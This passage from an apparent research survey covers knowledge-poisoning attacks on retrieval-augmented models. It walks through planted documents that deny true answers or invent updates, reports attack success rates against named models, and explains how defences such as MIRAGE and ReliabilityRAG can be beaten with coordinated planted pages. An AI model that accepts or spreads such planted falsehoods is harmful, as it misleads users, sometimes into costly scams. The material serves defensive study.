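Inventing an event helped, but making it fit the remembered facts added nothing measurable at that stage. The largest gain came from the fuller writing. Against MADAM-RAG, the fitting step did raise the ASR from 52% to 64%, and it may matter more once the document is well written. Still, these results support a weaker explanation than the one Wang and colleagues favour, which is that models accept a story about why the answer has changed and may not check closely whether it agrees with the rest of their memory.

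One of their examples shows how each check can fail. The question is who has won the most NBA Most Valuable Player awards, and the answer is Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, with six. The planted page described an invented revision of the league's records that transferred one of his awards to Michael Jordan.

- AstuteRAG's model wrote down the right answer, called it undisputed, and then answered Jordan.
- FaithfulRAG's model listed six awards for Abdul-Jabbar and five for Jordan, treated the revision as newer information and reported no conflict.
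- MADAM-RAG's aggregator at first dismissed the revision as unsupported. Four agents settled on Abdul-Jabbar and one held out for Jordan, and the final answer included both.

AstuteRAG's failure here resembles the gap Yu and colleagues described, in which a model detects a problem but still repeats the falsehood. MADAM-RAG fails because of the feature that lets it keep separate birth years for two people named Michael Jordan. The aggregator has to distinguish a lone dissenting agent with a second valid answer from one with a false document, and an agent that keeps repeating a falsehood can make it look like a legitimate alternative. The researchers chose this single example, so it doesn't show how common each failure is.

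### Naming the true answer and rejecting it

The attack in *DenialRAG* takes nearly the opposite approach, planting a document that names the true answer, calls it a mistake and gives a reason for the supposed error. This helped in tests on four models, though an attacker might expect naming the true answer to backfire by triggering the model's memory of it. Averaged over three question sets, the attack succeeded 75% of the time with the full document, 67% when the document rejected the true answer without naming it, and 58% when it contained no rejection.

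Accurate passages did little to weaken the attack. On Natural Questions, it still succeeded 93% of the time against Mistral-7B and 83% against Llama-3.1-8B when 19 clean passages accompanied the planted one.

The study compared this attack with others on eight models, using only questions that the system answered correctly before poisoning. These are average success rates over the same three question sets as in the PURPOSE study, without any defence. The "Update" column gives the rates for the reworded CorruptRAG:

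| Model | Denial | Update |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 90% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86% | 72% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85% | 80% |
| GPT-5-mini | 74% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 52% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 84% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40% | 79% |

GPT-5.5, the newest OpenAI model in the test, rejected most of the denials but accepted most of the updates. That fits the idea that a well-informed model can recognise a flat contradiction of its stored knowledge but has less basis for rejecting a claim that the facts have changed. Newer models weren't always harder to fool, since GPT-5.2 was easier to fool than the older GPT-4o with both attacks.

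The study then tested five defences on six of the models. Four of them are AstuteRAG, TrustRAG, RobustRAG and rewording the question (Paraphrase). The fifth, InstructRAG, is here a skeptical instruction in the prompt. These are the average success rates for the denial attack:

| Model | None | Paraphrase | InstructRAG | TrustRAG | RobustRAG | AstuteRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 90% | 81% | 87% | 56% | 24% | 79% |
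| Llama-3.1-8B | 86% | 78% | 79% | 51% | 26% | 48% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85% | 76% | 48% | 49% | 17% | 33% |
| GPT-5-mini | 74% | 61% | 20% | 41% | 14% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 60% | 22% | 41% | 20% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 52% | 46% | 23% | 26% | 7% | 51% |

The skeptical prompt had almost no effect on the attack's success rate against Mistral-7B but cut it by more than two thirds for GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2. Su and colleagues had found a similar divide between weaker and stronger models. AstuteRAG was the best defence for GPT-5.2 but nearly useless for DeepSeek-V4-flash. In these cases the page itself stated both the true answer and the false one, so the contradiction was easy to find. The weaker results therefore come from judging the conflict badly. AstuteRAG's designers had warned that it depends on a model that reasons well and can follow complex instructions.

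RobustRAG gave the lowest rate for every model except GPT-5.2. But the study doesn't report accuracy or refusals with the defences on, so the table doesn't show whether that protection made the models less useful. In AstuteRAG's original tests, RobustRAG lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on ordinary search results from 53.7% to 45.6%, with many refusals.

The study also uses substring matching, which counts an attack as successful even if the answer mentions the false claim only to reject it. This could overstate attack success most for prompts that encourage a model to discuss its evidence.

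The two studies also report different results for the same combination of attack, model and defence. With GPT-5.2 and AstuteRAG on HotpotQA, the reworded CorruptRAG succeeded 7% of the time in *DenialRAG* and 49% in the PURPOSE study. Looser scoring can't explain the gap, because the lower rate came from the study with the looser rule. Each team recreated the attack separately, and *DenialRAG* excluded questions that the system got wrong without poisoning. Until someone reconciles the results, it would be unwise to assume that AstuteRAG protects GPT-5.2 from poisoning.

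### What a contradiction check can detect

A contradiction check can establish that a page and the model's memory cannot both be right, but not which is wrong. It finds nothing when they are compatible or when the model has no relevant memory:

| Retrieved page | Is the page right? | Does it contradict memory? |
|---|---|---|
| Planted page denies a correct memory | No | Yes |
| Accurate page corrects a faulty memory | Yes | Yes |
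| Planted page reports an invented change | No | No |
| Accurate page reports a real change | Yes | No |
| Planted page on a subject the model never learned | No | No |
| Accurate page on a subject the model never learned | Yes | No |

In each pair of rows, the check returns the same result for a true page and a false one. When there is a contradiction, the model can still use other clues, such as how sure it is of its memory and how many passages agree. AstuteRAG's 80% success on ordinary conflicts shows that these clues help. They help much less when a false page describes a change that never happened, because the model can be completely sure of the old answer and the accurate passages may all predate the supposed event.

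Even genuine documents can defeat the check. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy in which official guidance had changed, and gave models authentic documents from before the change. The outdated documents overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. When the prompt told the models to follow the document, the rates rose to 66% and 75%.

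In 50 of the cases, Ahmed and colleagues kept the old document the same and changed only the date on which the model had to answer, so that the guidance was either still in force or already replaced. This changed the models' answers only modestly. Once the prompt stated when the guidance had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched correctly in all 50 cases, and Llama-3.1-70B in 47 or 50, depending on the format.

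In that experiment the expiry date came from verified official sources. In a false update, an attacker claims without verification that the old answer no longer applies. A model that handles real updates well may therefore be more willing to accept false ones. Ranking newer documents higher would have the same drawback. Ahmed and colleagues' method for doing this cut errors from stale pages by 4.6 to 10 points when the dates were accurate, but an attacker can give a planted page any date.

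Better reasoning can help a check catch clumsy inventions, such as an event that couldn't change the answer or that conflicts with something else in the model's memory. But suppose Ruiz retires after the model's training ends, and a page reports it. An attacker could have published the same page, word for word, while she was still in the job. A check that uses only the page and the model's memory can't tell these cases apart, however good the reasoning. It must either accept both reports or reject both, which would leave the system unable to report news. Distinguishing them requires other evidence, such as who published the page or whether independent sources report the same event.

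## Trusting documents by source and by agreement

A system can use evidence about who published a page, or whether other pages agree with it, only if it decides separately how much to rely on each document, rather than choosing between the whole context and the model's memory. It can then ignore a planted page and keep the accurate ones retrieved with it.

### Turning down a single page

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CrAM*, developed an early method for this. CrAM takes a credibility score for each document and uses it to scale the attention that the model gives the document. It first rescales the scores:

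$$\bar s_i = \frac{s_i - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

The system rescales the documents' scores so that the highest is 1 and the lowest is 0. It multiplies the attention on each document by its rescaled score, then scales the results up so that they total 100% again.

Suppose three pages about Brackwater Pumps have credibility scores of 9, 6 and 3, which are rescaled to 1, 0.5 and 0. One attention head gives the pages 20%, 20% and 40% of its attention, and the question the other 20%. Each page's attention is multiplied by its rescaled score, and the results are adjusted to total 100%. The pages then get 40%, 20% and 0%, and the question gets 40%. The least credible page, which had the most attention from that head, now gets none. A skeptical prompt can't do this, because ordinary attention never falls to zero.

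CrAM changes only the attention heads that contribute most to wrong answers. To find them, Deng and colleagues took 100 questions with one false document each, blocked one head at a time from attending to that document, and measured how far the probability of the false answer fell. Changing every head instead lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy on Natural Questions from 36.9% to 22.4%.

The rescaling can also silence an accurate page. If four pages score 10 and a fifth scores 9, the fifth still gets 0.

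### Scores that a model has to estimate

Deng and colleagues gave the model four Wikipedia passages per question and one fake news story, written by GPT-3.5, that supported a wrong answer. In the "ideal" setting, they gave every Wikipedia passage a score of 10 and every fake story a score of 1, so the system was told which document was false. In a more realistic setting, GPT-3.5 estimated the scores. These are the percentages of exactly correct answers from Llama-3-8B:

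| Set-up | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 20.6 | 55.7 |
| Wikipedia passages only | 33.1 | 64.3 |
| Fake story added, no defence | 16.0 | 36.8 |
| CrAM, ideal scores | 36.9 | 64.4 |
| CrAM, estimated scores | 30.7 | 62.2 |
| Deleting low-scoring documents, estimated scores | 26.6 | 57.7 |

With ideal scores, the model did better on Natural Questions than it had without the fake stories, probably because the stories included the true answer while denying it. A model that discounted the denial could still use the answer. When Deng and colleagues blanked out the true answers, the model's score fell to 33.8%.

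With estimated scores, CrAM beat simple deletion by only 1.4 to 4.5 points across three models and both question sets. Most of the protection therefore came from having a usable score rather than from how the system applied it.

The prompt for that score told GPT-3.5 to judge each text from its own knowledge. The score therefore didn't depend on who published the document, and was another check against memory, this time a second model's. Given a random genuine document and a random fake one, GPT-3.5 would score the genuine one higher about 80% of the time. It would probably do much worse on a small firm's founding year, or on a false update about something that happened after its training.

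*ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scores single facts instead of whole documents. Its questions need facts from several documents, so one false fact can make the answer wrong. A model first breaks each document into facts with a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Brackwater Pumps, founded in, 1991). A second model scores each fact's credibility, again from memory. The system then ranks the facts by relevance to the question (weighted 0.4) and credibility (weighted 0.6). A language model links the best ones into short chains of reasoning, and the final answer comes from these chains.

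The study also reran CrAM, which allows a direct comparison. These are Llama-3-8B's percentages of exactly correct answers with one fake document per question, on HotpotQA and on MuSiQue, a harder set of the same type:

| Method | HotpotQA, ideal | HotpotQA, estimated | MuSiQue, ideal | MuSiQue, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores written into the prompt | 48.4 | 38.5 | 20.1 | 15.3 |
| CrAM | 50.8 | 33.4 | 19.8 | 8.3 |
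| ReliableRAG | 53.4 | 40.3 | 29.1 | 19.5 |

With no defence, the model scored 19.3% and 3.3%, so even estimated credibility scores helped a lot. But every method did worse with estimated scores than with ideal ones, and CrAM did so much worse that showing the model the scores worked better, so results with ideal scores are a poor guide to which method to use.

ReliableRAG's estimated scores contributed little. Without the scoring step, the system still reached 37.8% on HotpotQA and 17.2% on MuSiQue, within 2.5 points of the results in the table, and it did no worse on a third question set. Under realistic conditions, then, most of the improvement came from organising the facts into chains.

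Single facts were also harder to judge than whole documents. The estimator ranked a random fact from a genuine document above one from a fake document 67% of the time, compared with 86% for whole documents. Part of that gap arises because fake documents also contain true facts, and the test counted a high score for one of those as a mistake. In a simplified version of the system, using a stronger estimator, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, instead of the small default model raised the HotpotQA score from 34.4% to 41.3%.

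The simplest option is to ask the model to rate its documents before it answers. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) tested this on TruthfulQA with a system that already flagged disagreements between sources for the model. Accuracy for gpt-oss-20b rose from 85.03% to 85.19%, about one more correct answer out of roughly 800 questions.

### Answering from each page separately

When a model reads ten pages together, one of them can discredit the other nine, as CorruptRAG's documents try to do. RobustRAG, the defence that Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, introduced, prevents this by keeping the pages apart. The model answers the question from each page, or each small group of pages, without seeing the rest. The system then combines the answers in one of two ways:

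- **By keyword.** It counts how many answers contain each keyword and asks the model for a final answer based only on the common ones. A planted page that repeats "1991" fifty times still adds one to the count.
- **By probability.** At each step of writing, it combines the next-token probabilities from all the groups. With ten groups, one planted page can move the average probability of any token by at most 0.1.

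Because a planted page has so little influence, Xiang and colleagues can prove that the answers to some questions will stay correct whatever the page contains. The proof covers false updates as well as crude lies, and it holds even if the attacker knows everything about the system. Most of their tests allow one malicious passage among ten. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, their system, RobustRAG, answered 71% of questions correctly without an attack, and the proof covered 38%. Ordinary RAG answered 69% correctly, with no such guarantee.

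The guarantee requires useful, accurate passages to outnumber malicious ones. Irrelevant passages don't count, so ten retrieved pages may contain only one or two that can outvote an attacker. This helps explain why RobustRAG did well in *DenialRAG*'s tests, with one planted document per question, but less well in the 13-attack benchmark, with five per question.

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, add a ranking of the pages by reliability. Three of RobustRAG's designers also worked on this system, which has four steps:

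1. The model answers the question from each page alone.
2. A small model trained to compare statements checks every pair of answers for contradictions.
3. The system finds the largest set of pages whose answers don't contradict one another. If several sets are equally large, it takes the one with the higher-ranked pages.
4. The model reads that set together and writes the final answer.

With a perfect contradiction checker, this method would select exactly the accurate pages whenever fewer than half were malicious. For an imperfect checker, Shen and colleagues prove that if at most one page in five is malicious, the chance of selecting a malicious page shrinks towards zero as the number of pages grows.

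The conditions are demanding, though. The checker must wrongly report a contradiction between two accurate pages less than 1/(2*m*) of the time, where *m* is the number of accurate pages. That is about 6% for ten pages with two planted, and about 3% for twenty pages with four planted. The checker in the study is about 91% accurate on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. Those tests also ask it to recognise agreement, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they leave little room for error.

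The proof also assumes that the checker will usually find a contradiction between a planted page and each accurate one, but many accurate pages don't mention the disputed fact. Suppose the system retrieves ten pages about pump makers. One correctly dates Brackwater Pumps to 1984, two planted pages give 1991, and seven omit the year. If the checker treats the seven pages that omit the year as compatible with either date, they form a consistent set of nine with the planted pages, but a set of only eight with the correct page. The attacker therefore wins even though only a fifth of the pages are malicious.

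With one planted page instead of two, the sets would be equally large and rank would break the tie. Whether that helps depends on how pages are ranked. Xiang and colleagues do not rely on ranking or dates because attackers can manipulate both. Shen and colleagues, who had web search in mind, assume that high positions are harder to capture. Search engines have fought such manipulation for more than two decades, but the retrievers in most poisoning experiments rank pages only by similarity to the question. In *ToxicRAG*'s tests, PoisonedRAG's documents usually ranked first, so favouring the top result would have helped the attacker.

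### When source and agreement conflict

Eletter, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, combine both kinds of evidence. MIRAGE treats each sentence in the retrieved pages as a claim and looks for agreement and contradiction between claims on different pages. It scores every claim as

$$s = \ln(1 + n) + 0.5\,t + 0.3\,r$$

where *n* is the number of other claims that support it, *t* is the trust assigned to the website, and *r* is the page's relevance to the question. Trust is 0.90 for an encyclopedia, 0.80 for a government or university site, 0.50 for a typical .com address and 0.20 for a forum.

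Leaving out relevance, and assuming that each page makes the claim once, the scores are:

| Pages making the claim | Score on forums | Score on encyclopedias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 1.14 |
| 3 | 1.20 | 1.55 |

A single page scores higher if it comes from a more reputable site. But two forum pages that agree outscore a single encyclopedia page, and three outscore two encyclopedia pages that agree. Eletter and colleagues designed the scoring this way so that a single trusted source can't override broad disagreement. This also lets an attacker make up for a lack of reputation by publishing one more page.

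MIRAGE next looks for a consistent set of claims. It totals the scores of the claims in each set, then adds up to 1 for each pair that agrees and subtracts up to 1 for each pair that conflicts. Suppose two planted forum pages give 1991, an encyclopedia correctly gives 1984, and the checker is certain about every pair. The two forum claims together score 2.59, compared with 1.04 for all three claims and 0.45 for the encyclopedia's alone, so MIRAGE keeps the forum claims and drops the true year.

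As a final step, MIRAGE discards all the retrieved pages and has the model answer from memory if the surviving claims come from only one website or if nearly all the links between them are contradictions.

The published results are strong. The tests used four sets of questions that call for long answers, and GPT-4o-mini altered none, half or all of the retrieved pages. The scores run from 0 to 100 and reward answers whose claims match evidence from a separate web search:

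| Pages altered | GPT-4o-mini, ordinary RAG | With MIRAGE | Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary RAG | With MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.3 | 87.6 | 70.6 | 76.4 |
| Half | 53.9 | 83.4 | 41.7 | 71.9 |
| All | 39.9 | 78.0 | 25.1 | 70.3 |

Without retrieval, the models scored 75.9 and 68.6. When every page was false, the gate rejected them for every question, so the bottom row mostly measures the models' memory, helped by a more cautious prompt.

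The test also favoured a defence based on agreement, because GPT-4o-mini altered each page separately. One page might have the wrong year and another an invented committee, and errors like these rarely support one another. An attacker who has chosen a single false answer will make every planted page repeat it. Eletter and colleagues acknowledge that coordinated falsehoods may look trustworthy to their system.

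The perfect rejection rate may have another explanation. The prompt for altering pages forbade web addresses in the text, and the study doesn't report whether the system kept each page's original address on file. If it didn't, all the altered pages would have counted as one unknown website, and the gate would have rejected them whatever they contained.

### Planted pages that agree

Agreement between pages is good evidence only when their claims come from independent sources. MIRAGE's scoring requires only that supporting claims appear on different pages, and its gate requires two different websites. One person can publish on two websites in an afternoon, and the scammers who plant false customer-service numbers already post matching content across many sites.

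As written, the formula even counts supporting sentences instead of pages. If two planted forum pages each state the false year in three sentences, each of those sentences has three supporters and scores 1.49, which is higher than the score for two encyclopedia pages that agree. Counting each website once would fix this, but not the larger problem that one author can run several websites. Cordon-MAS also rewards agreement, and its auditor missed most false claims that supported each other.

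MIRAGE also runs a second search on its most relevant claims, adding words such as "myth", "dispute" and "correction" to find pages that contradict them. An attacker could exploit this safeguard. A page in CorruptRAG's style, which describes 1984 as an old error since corrected, would match the search very well, and the system could then penalise the true claim because of it. Eletter and colleagues didn't test this kind of attack. The second search does help against uncoordinated errors, since removing it lowered GPT-4o-mini's average from 83.4 to 71.0 when half the pages were false.

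### Recorded and asserted provenance

A document's provenance is its origin and history. Some of it the system can record for itself when it collects the document, and some of it the document merely asserts:

| Detail | Recorded by the system | Asserted in the document |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | The address it fetched the page from | A ministry's name at the top of the page |
| Date | The day it first fetched the page | "Updated this week" |
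| Author | The account that uploaded the file | A byline |
| Support | Other pages it has fetched | "Three registries confirm this" |

An attacker can write any claim into a document, but needs access to the trusted site or account to change what the system records. A defence should therefore base trust on recorded details and check asserted ones like any other claim.

Models don't reliably distinguish the two. PURPOSE's attack, for example, worked better when the false story named authorities. Liu and colleagues describe a similar failure with ordinary web pages. Asked whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore, the model first answered correctly that only importing and selling it are. After reviewing the conflicts among its sources, it switched to the wrong answer, explaining that several "authoritative documents" said so.

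MIRAGE normally judges a passage's source by its recorded address, but when there is none, it uses a web address found in the passage's text. A planted passage that links to Wikipedia could therefore get a trust of 0.90 instead of the 0.40 for an unknown source. MIRAGE can also misjudge recorded addresses, because its rules match fragments of text. It can treat any site with "wiki" in its name as an encyclopedia, and it gives a discussion site without "forum" in its address the higher trust of a typical .com.

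A false edit on a trusted site is harder to deal with, since the recorded provenance is correct and only the content is wrong. Wikipedia is vulnerable to such edits, and scammers have put false phone numbers on government and university websites, to which MIRAGE assigns a trust score of 0.80. Checking whether documents agree helps here, because two forum pages with the right year outscore an altered encyclopedia page. This protection weakens if other sites have copied the altered text, since each copy looks like independent support.

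RobustRAG's threat model includes altered passages as well as added ones. Altering a page can do more damage than adding one. Suppose three retrieved pages give the true year, 1984. If an attacker adds a false page in place of an irrelevant one, the true year still leads by three to one. If the attacker alters one of the three, the lead falls to two to one. A system could also record how long a sentence has been on a page and which account added it, which might expose a recent edit by a new user. MIRAGE records only the website, so a sentence added this morning gets as much trust as one that readers have left in place on the same site for ten years.

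### Searching again before deciding

All these defences choose among pages that the system has already retrieved. If planted pages have displaced every accurate one, counting or scoring the remaining pages cannot recover the right answer. *Socrates-RAG* (Zhao, Zou and Liu, 2026) lets the system search again before answering. The system lists the competing answers, identifies a fact that would decide between them, and searches for that fact. After at most two extra searches, it answers with citations or declines to answer.

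Zhao and colleagues tested it on 48 invented scenarios about archives and vaults, so that no model could answer from memory. Each began with a provisional notice and several planted pages that all gave the same false answer. An official record with the right answer was in the collection but not among the first results. In half the scenarios, one search could find the record. The rest required two searches, the first to find a clue, such as the name of an archive, to use in the second.

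| Method | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socrates-RAG | 45 | 0 | 3 |
| Ordinary extra searches | 38 | 1 | 9 |
| TrustRAG | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| RobustRAG | 0 | 48 | 0 |

RobustRAG gave 48 wrong answers when the attacker controlled the majority of the documents. TrustRAG did better, declining to answer half the time. The comparison puts both systems at a disadvantage because they couldn't search and so had no way to reach the right answer.

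Most of the benefit came from simply searching again, since ordinary follow-up searches by the same model found 38 of the 48 answers. Socrates-RAG did better only in the two-step scenarios, where it solved 21 of 24, compared with 14 for ordinary searches. It usually put the newly found clue into its second search, while the ordinary method kept using broad terms and retrieved more copies of the planted claim. But Socrates-RAG produced 1.8 times as much text and took 1.6 times as long.

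Nobody wrote the planted pages to defeat this method, and an attacker who tried might get past its last check by planting a convincing imitation of an official record. The system releases an answer only if the cited pages include an official record that states the answer, or a chain of records that leads to it. The check uses only the documents' text and the labels the model cites, so it relies on what each document claims about its source. Checking that the record came from the registry's own web address would make the forgery much harder.

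## When should doubt be the default?

Source checks and extra searches settle some conflicts between a page and a model's memory. For the rest, a system needs a default. It can give the page's answer, the remembered answer or both, or it can decline to answer. The best default depends on how often the pages are right, how much harm each kind of mistake does and what the user asked for.

### Counting errors and weighing harm

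Suppose a model retrieves 1,000 documents that each contradict what it remembers. Of these, 950 are genuine updates, such as a new chief executive or a changed price, and an attacker planted the other 50 to displace a correct memory. A system that always follows the document makes 50 errors, while one that always relies on its memory makes 950.

That mix is plausible for facts that change often. The founding year of Brackwater Pumps never changes, so an accurate page contradicts the model only if the model learned the wrong year. If the attacker plants 50 false pages about fixed facts like this, and only 30 accurate pages correct the model, a model that follows the pages makes 50 errors, while one that doubts them makes 30.

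Some mistakes also do more harm than others. An outdated price is a nuisance, but a scammer's phone number can cost someone their savings. Let *q* be the poisoned share of the conflicting documents, *H* the harm from repeating a planted falsehood and *S* the harm from giving an outdated answer. Doubting does less harm when

$$qH > (1-q)S, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \frac{H}{S} > \frac{1-q}{q}$$

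| Genuine corrections | Planted pages | Errors if following | Errors if doubting | Doubting does less harm if *H*/*S* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950 | 50 | 50 | 950 | 19 |
| 200 | 50 | 50 | 200 | 4 |
| 30 | 50 | 50 | 30 | 0.6 |

The example assumes that every page is right unless an attacker wrote it, but ordinary pages can be wrong too. Wang, Wan and colleagues found that when ordinary Google results conflicted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's memory, the results were right only 52.6% of the time. At that rate, a model that always followed the results would make 474 errors per 1,000 conflicts even without an attacker, and one that always doubted them would make 526. A developer therefore needs to measure how often conflicting pages are right before choosing a default.

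### Why the average misleads

When 5% of pages are poisoned, the risk can vary from question to question. The 50 planted pages might all give false support numbers for the same five airlines. If someone asks for one of those numbers, every conflicting page may be false, while other questions would retrieve no planted pages. Zou and colleagues' attack also targeted a narrow set of questions.

The attacker can also adapt to the default. Suppose a developer makes the system follow pages on changing facts and rely on memory for stable ones. If the attacker targets stable facts with all 50 pages, the system makes only 30 errors, all of them missed corrections. If the attacker rewrites the pages as news of recent changes, the system still makes those 30 errors and also repeats 50 falsehoods. PURPOSE's false updates are pages of this kind.

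Past logs are therefore a poor guide to future risk. It is more useful to know who can add text to the collection, and what they would gain from a false answer to a particular question.

### The same passage under different instructions

*Task Matters* tested whether models can adapt their use of a passage to the task. The researchers asked each of six models the same questions in several wordings and kept only the facts on which that model's answers were consistent. They then paired each fact with a passage that agreed with it, a plausible one that contradicted it and an absurd one. If a model attributed the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to boulders, the plausible passage might attribute them to Mars's gravity and the absurd one to an alien dance party.

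Conflict between the passage and the model's memory made little difference when the task was to copy a sentence from the passage, but mattered much more when the model had to choose a source. When GPT-5.2 was told to answer from memory alone, it scored 89.2% with a passage that agreed with it, 71.8% with an absurd one and 33.7% with a plausible one. When told to use only the passage, it scored about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with agreeing ones. It therefore relied partly on the passage when told to ignore it, and partly on memory when told to use only the passage. Stronger or weaker wording changed the overall scores but not this pattern.

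The 33.7% doesn't measure factual errors. The plausible passages came from question sets in which more than one answer is acceptable, so GPT-5.2 may have given a defensible answer. But it didn't keep to the source it was supposed to use, and a skeptical mode depends on the model being able to do so.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* offers a reason studies disagree about whether models follow documents. The quality of the document matters most when a model is given one document and a question, but the strength of the model's memory matters more if it has also committed to an answer. An instruction that names the source to use can outweigh both.

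The tests paired 450 questions, mostly about films, books and their makers, with one-sentence false claims. When Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash saw only the claim and the question, they repeated the claim 98% to 99% of the time. When they first answered from memory and then saw the claim, the rate fell to 85% for Claude and 84% for GPT-5.5, but only to 96% for Gemini. Just telling GPT-5.5 what it had answered earlier had almost no effect. A developer could use the two-step procedure at little expense. But every claim in the test was false, so the results don't show how often the procedure would make a model reject a genuine update.

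The instruction had the largest effect. On 100 of the questions, all five models almost always repeated the claim when told to use only the document. The other instruction warned that the document might contain errors and told the model to use its own knowledge instead. These are the numbers of responses under that instruction, calculated from the published rates:

| Model | False claim | Remembered answer | Neither |
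|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 77 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5 | 61 | 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 45 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 41 | 40 | 19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 63 | 26 | 11 |

Gemini avoided the false claim as well as the other two closed models did, but in about half its responses it also failed to give its earlier answer. The study's headline rates don't show this because they leave out the last column. Some of those responses may be refusals or hedges, and others may be answers that the scoring program failed to recognise. The remembered answers weren't always right either, since without documents the five models answered only 40% to 62% of the full set correctly.

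Doubt again worked best on familiar subjects. Under the same instruction, Llama repeated 56% of the claims about the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia readers and 27% of the claims about those with the most. For Claude, the rates were 12% and zero.

Ideally, a model would resist claims in its context mainly when its own memory is right. In the version of the test that told models their earlier answer, Llama followed the false claim 57% of the time when that answer had been right and 83% of the time when it had been wrong. The other four models showed no significant difference, so a developer can't rely on a model to resist more when its memory is right.

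GPT-5.5 resisted the single-sentence claims far better than GPT-5.2 resisted plausible passages in *Task Matters*. The models and question formats differ, but a full passage is probably also harder to dismiss than a single sentence. The single-sentence results may therefore overstate how safe a skeptical instruction would be against a carefully written page.

### Declining to answer, or showing both answers

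A system doesn't have to pick a side. Return to the 950 genuine updates and 50 planted pages, and suppose that an outdated answer does 1 unit of harm, a planted falsehood 20 and a refusal half a unit:

| Policy | Total harm |
|---|---|
| Follow the page | 50 × 20 = 1,000 |
| Keep to memory | 950 × 1 = 950 |
| Decline to answer | 1,000 × 0.5 = 500 |

Declining to answer does the least harm here because both other policies are very harmful. If a planted falsehood did no more harm than an outdated answer, following the retrieved document would do only 50 units of harm, and declining would do ten times as much. Declining therefore makes sense for a bank's phone number but not for a film's running time.

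If a system declines whenever sources disagree, an attacker can also stop it from answering a question by getting one contradictory page retrieved. Someone could hide a product recall this way, for example, even if the system never treated the false page as true. Systems built to decline can also be frustrating in ordinary use. Cordon-MAS answered only 60% of questions when no documents were poisoned.

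Showing both answers keeps the information available but leaves the choice to the reader. In the example above, suppose readers pick the right answer with probability *a*, whichever type of page they face. The total harm is then (1 − *a*) × (950 + 1,000), which is less than the harm from declining only if *a* is above about 74%. An editor with access to company records might choose correctly that often, but a traveller who sees two phone numbers for an airline may simply call the first.

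Models also have trouble reporting both answers when passages conflict. In one of the *Task Matters* tests, they received a passage that agreed with their memory and a plausible one that contradicted it, and had to identify both answers as possible. Their F1 scores, which penalise missed and wrong answers, ranged from 41 to 61 out of 100. GPT-5.2 scored 59.7, slightly below the much smaller OLMo2-13B.

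When a model reports that its sources disagree, the report is more useful if it includes the evidence a reader needs to decide between them. For example, "The 2026 company history gives 1991, but the business registry gives 1984" is better than "Sources give 1984 or 1991." Including this evidence also makes readers less likely to treat a single planted page as one side of a balanced dispute.

### Can a page change the setting?

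An attacker would benefit from a page that made a skeptical model start following its context again. No published study appears to have tested this as a separate attack, but *Task Matters* comes close. The researchers lengthened contradictory passages by adding an explanation of why the model's remembered answer was wrong or by repeating the passage.

Explanations and repetition both made the models rely more on the context. Explanations improved results when the models were supposed to use the passage, but worsened them when the models were supposed to answer from memory. Repetition did less damage to answers from memory. When the models were supposed to report both answers, repetition reduced the total number of errors, but the share of errors that gave only the contradictory answer rose from 23% to 48%.

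The text of a page can therefore make a model rely more on its context, even if the instruction stays the same and the page contains no command. CorruptRAG is consistent with this, since a warning in the prompt had little effect on the attack.

A developer can at least stop retrieved pages from changing the setting by storing it in the program instead of in text the model reads. The mode priors in Intent-Guided Decoding are an example. A page can't rewrite them, but it can still affect how the model behaves within the chosen mode.

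### Refusing commands and doubting claims

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, ranks instructions in a chain of command. OpenAI's own rules come first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. Quoted text and tool outputs, including retrieved web pages, have "No Authority". A model should ignore instructions in them unless a higher-level instruction "delegates authority" to that text.

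Under this rule, unquoted text in the user's message counts as coming from the user, so a developer who pastes retrieved passages there without marking them may give an attacker's words the user's authority.

In one example in the Spec, a user asks the model to follow the security procedures on a company wiki. An attacker has altered the page so that the procedures now include turning off two-factor authentication and giving outsiders administrative access. The model should point out that these steps look wrong and ask for confirmation before acting. This works because the steps are suspicious. The model would have no similar reason to question a changed founding year on the same wiki.

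The first Model Spec, quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, required models to treat instructions in retrieved text "as information rather than instructions to follow". That rule guards against prompt injection but not knowledge poisoning, because a poisoned page contains false information and no instructions.

OpenAI has since updated the Spec several times. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which is closer to doubting claims. But such a premise is often an assumption in the user's question, while a claim planted in a retrieved document usually arrives after the question.

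The October 2026 version reorganised the Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and honesty. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged" from the previous version. The new version lists manipulation by third parties as a main source of risk and adds guidance on memories, past conversations and context from tools (KIberblick, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026). The Spec describes intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

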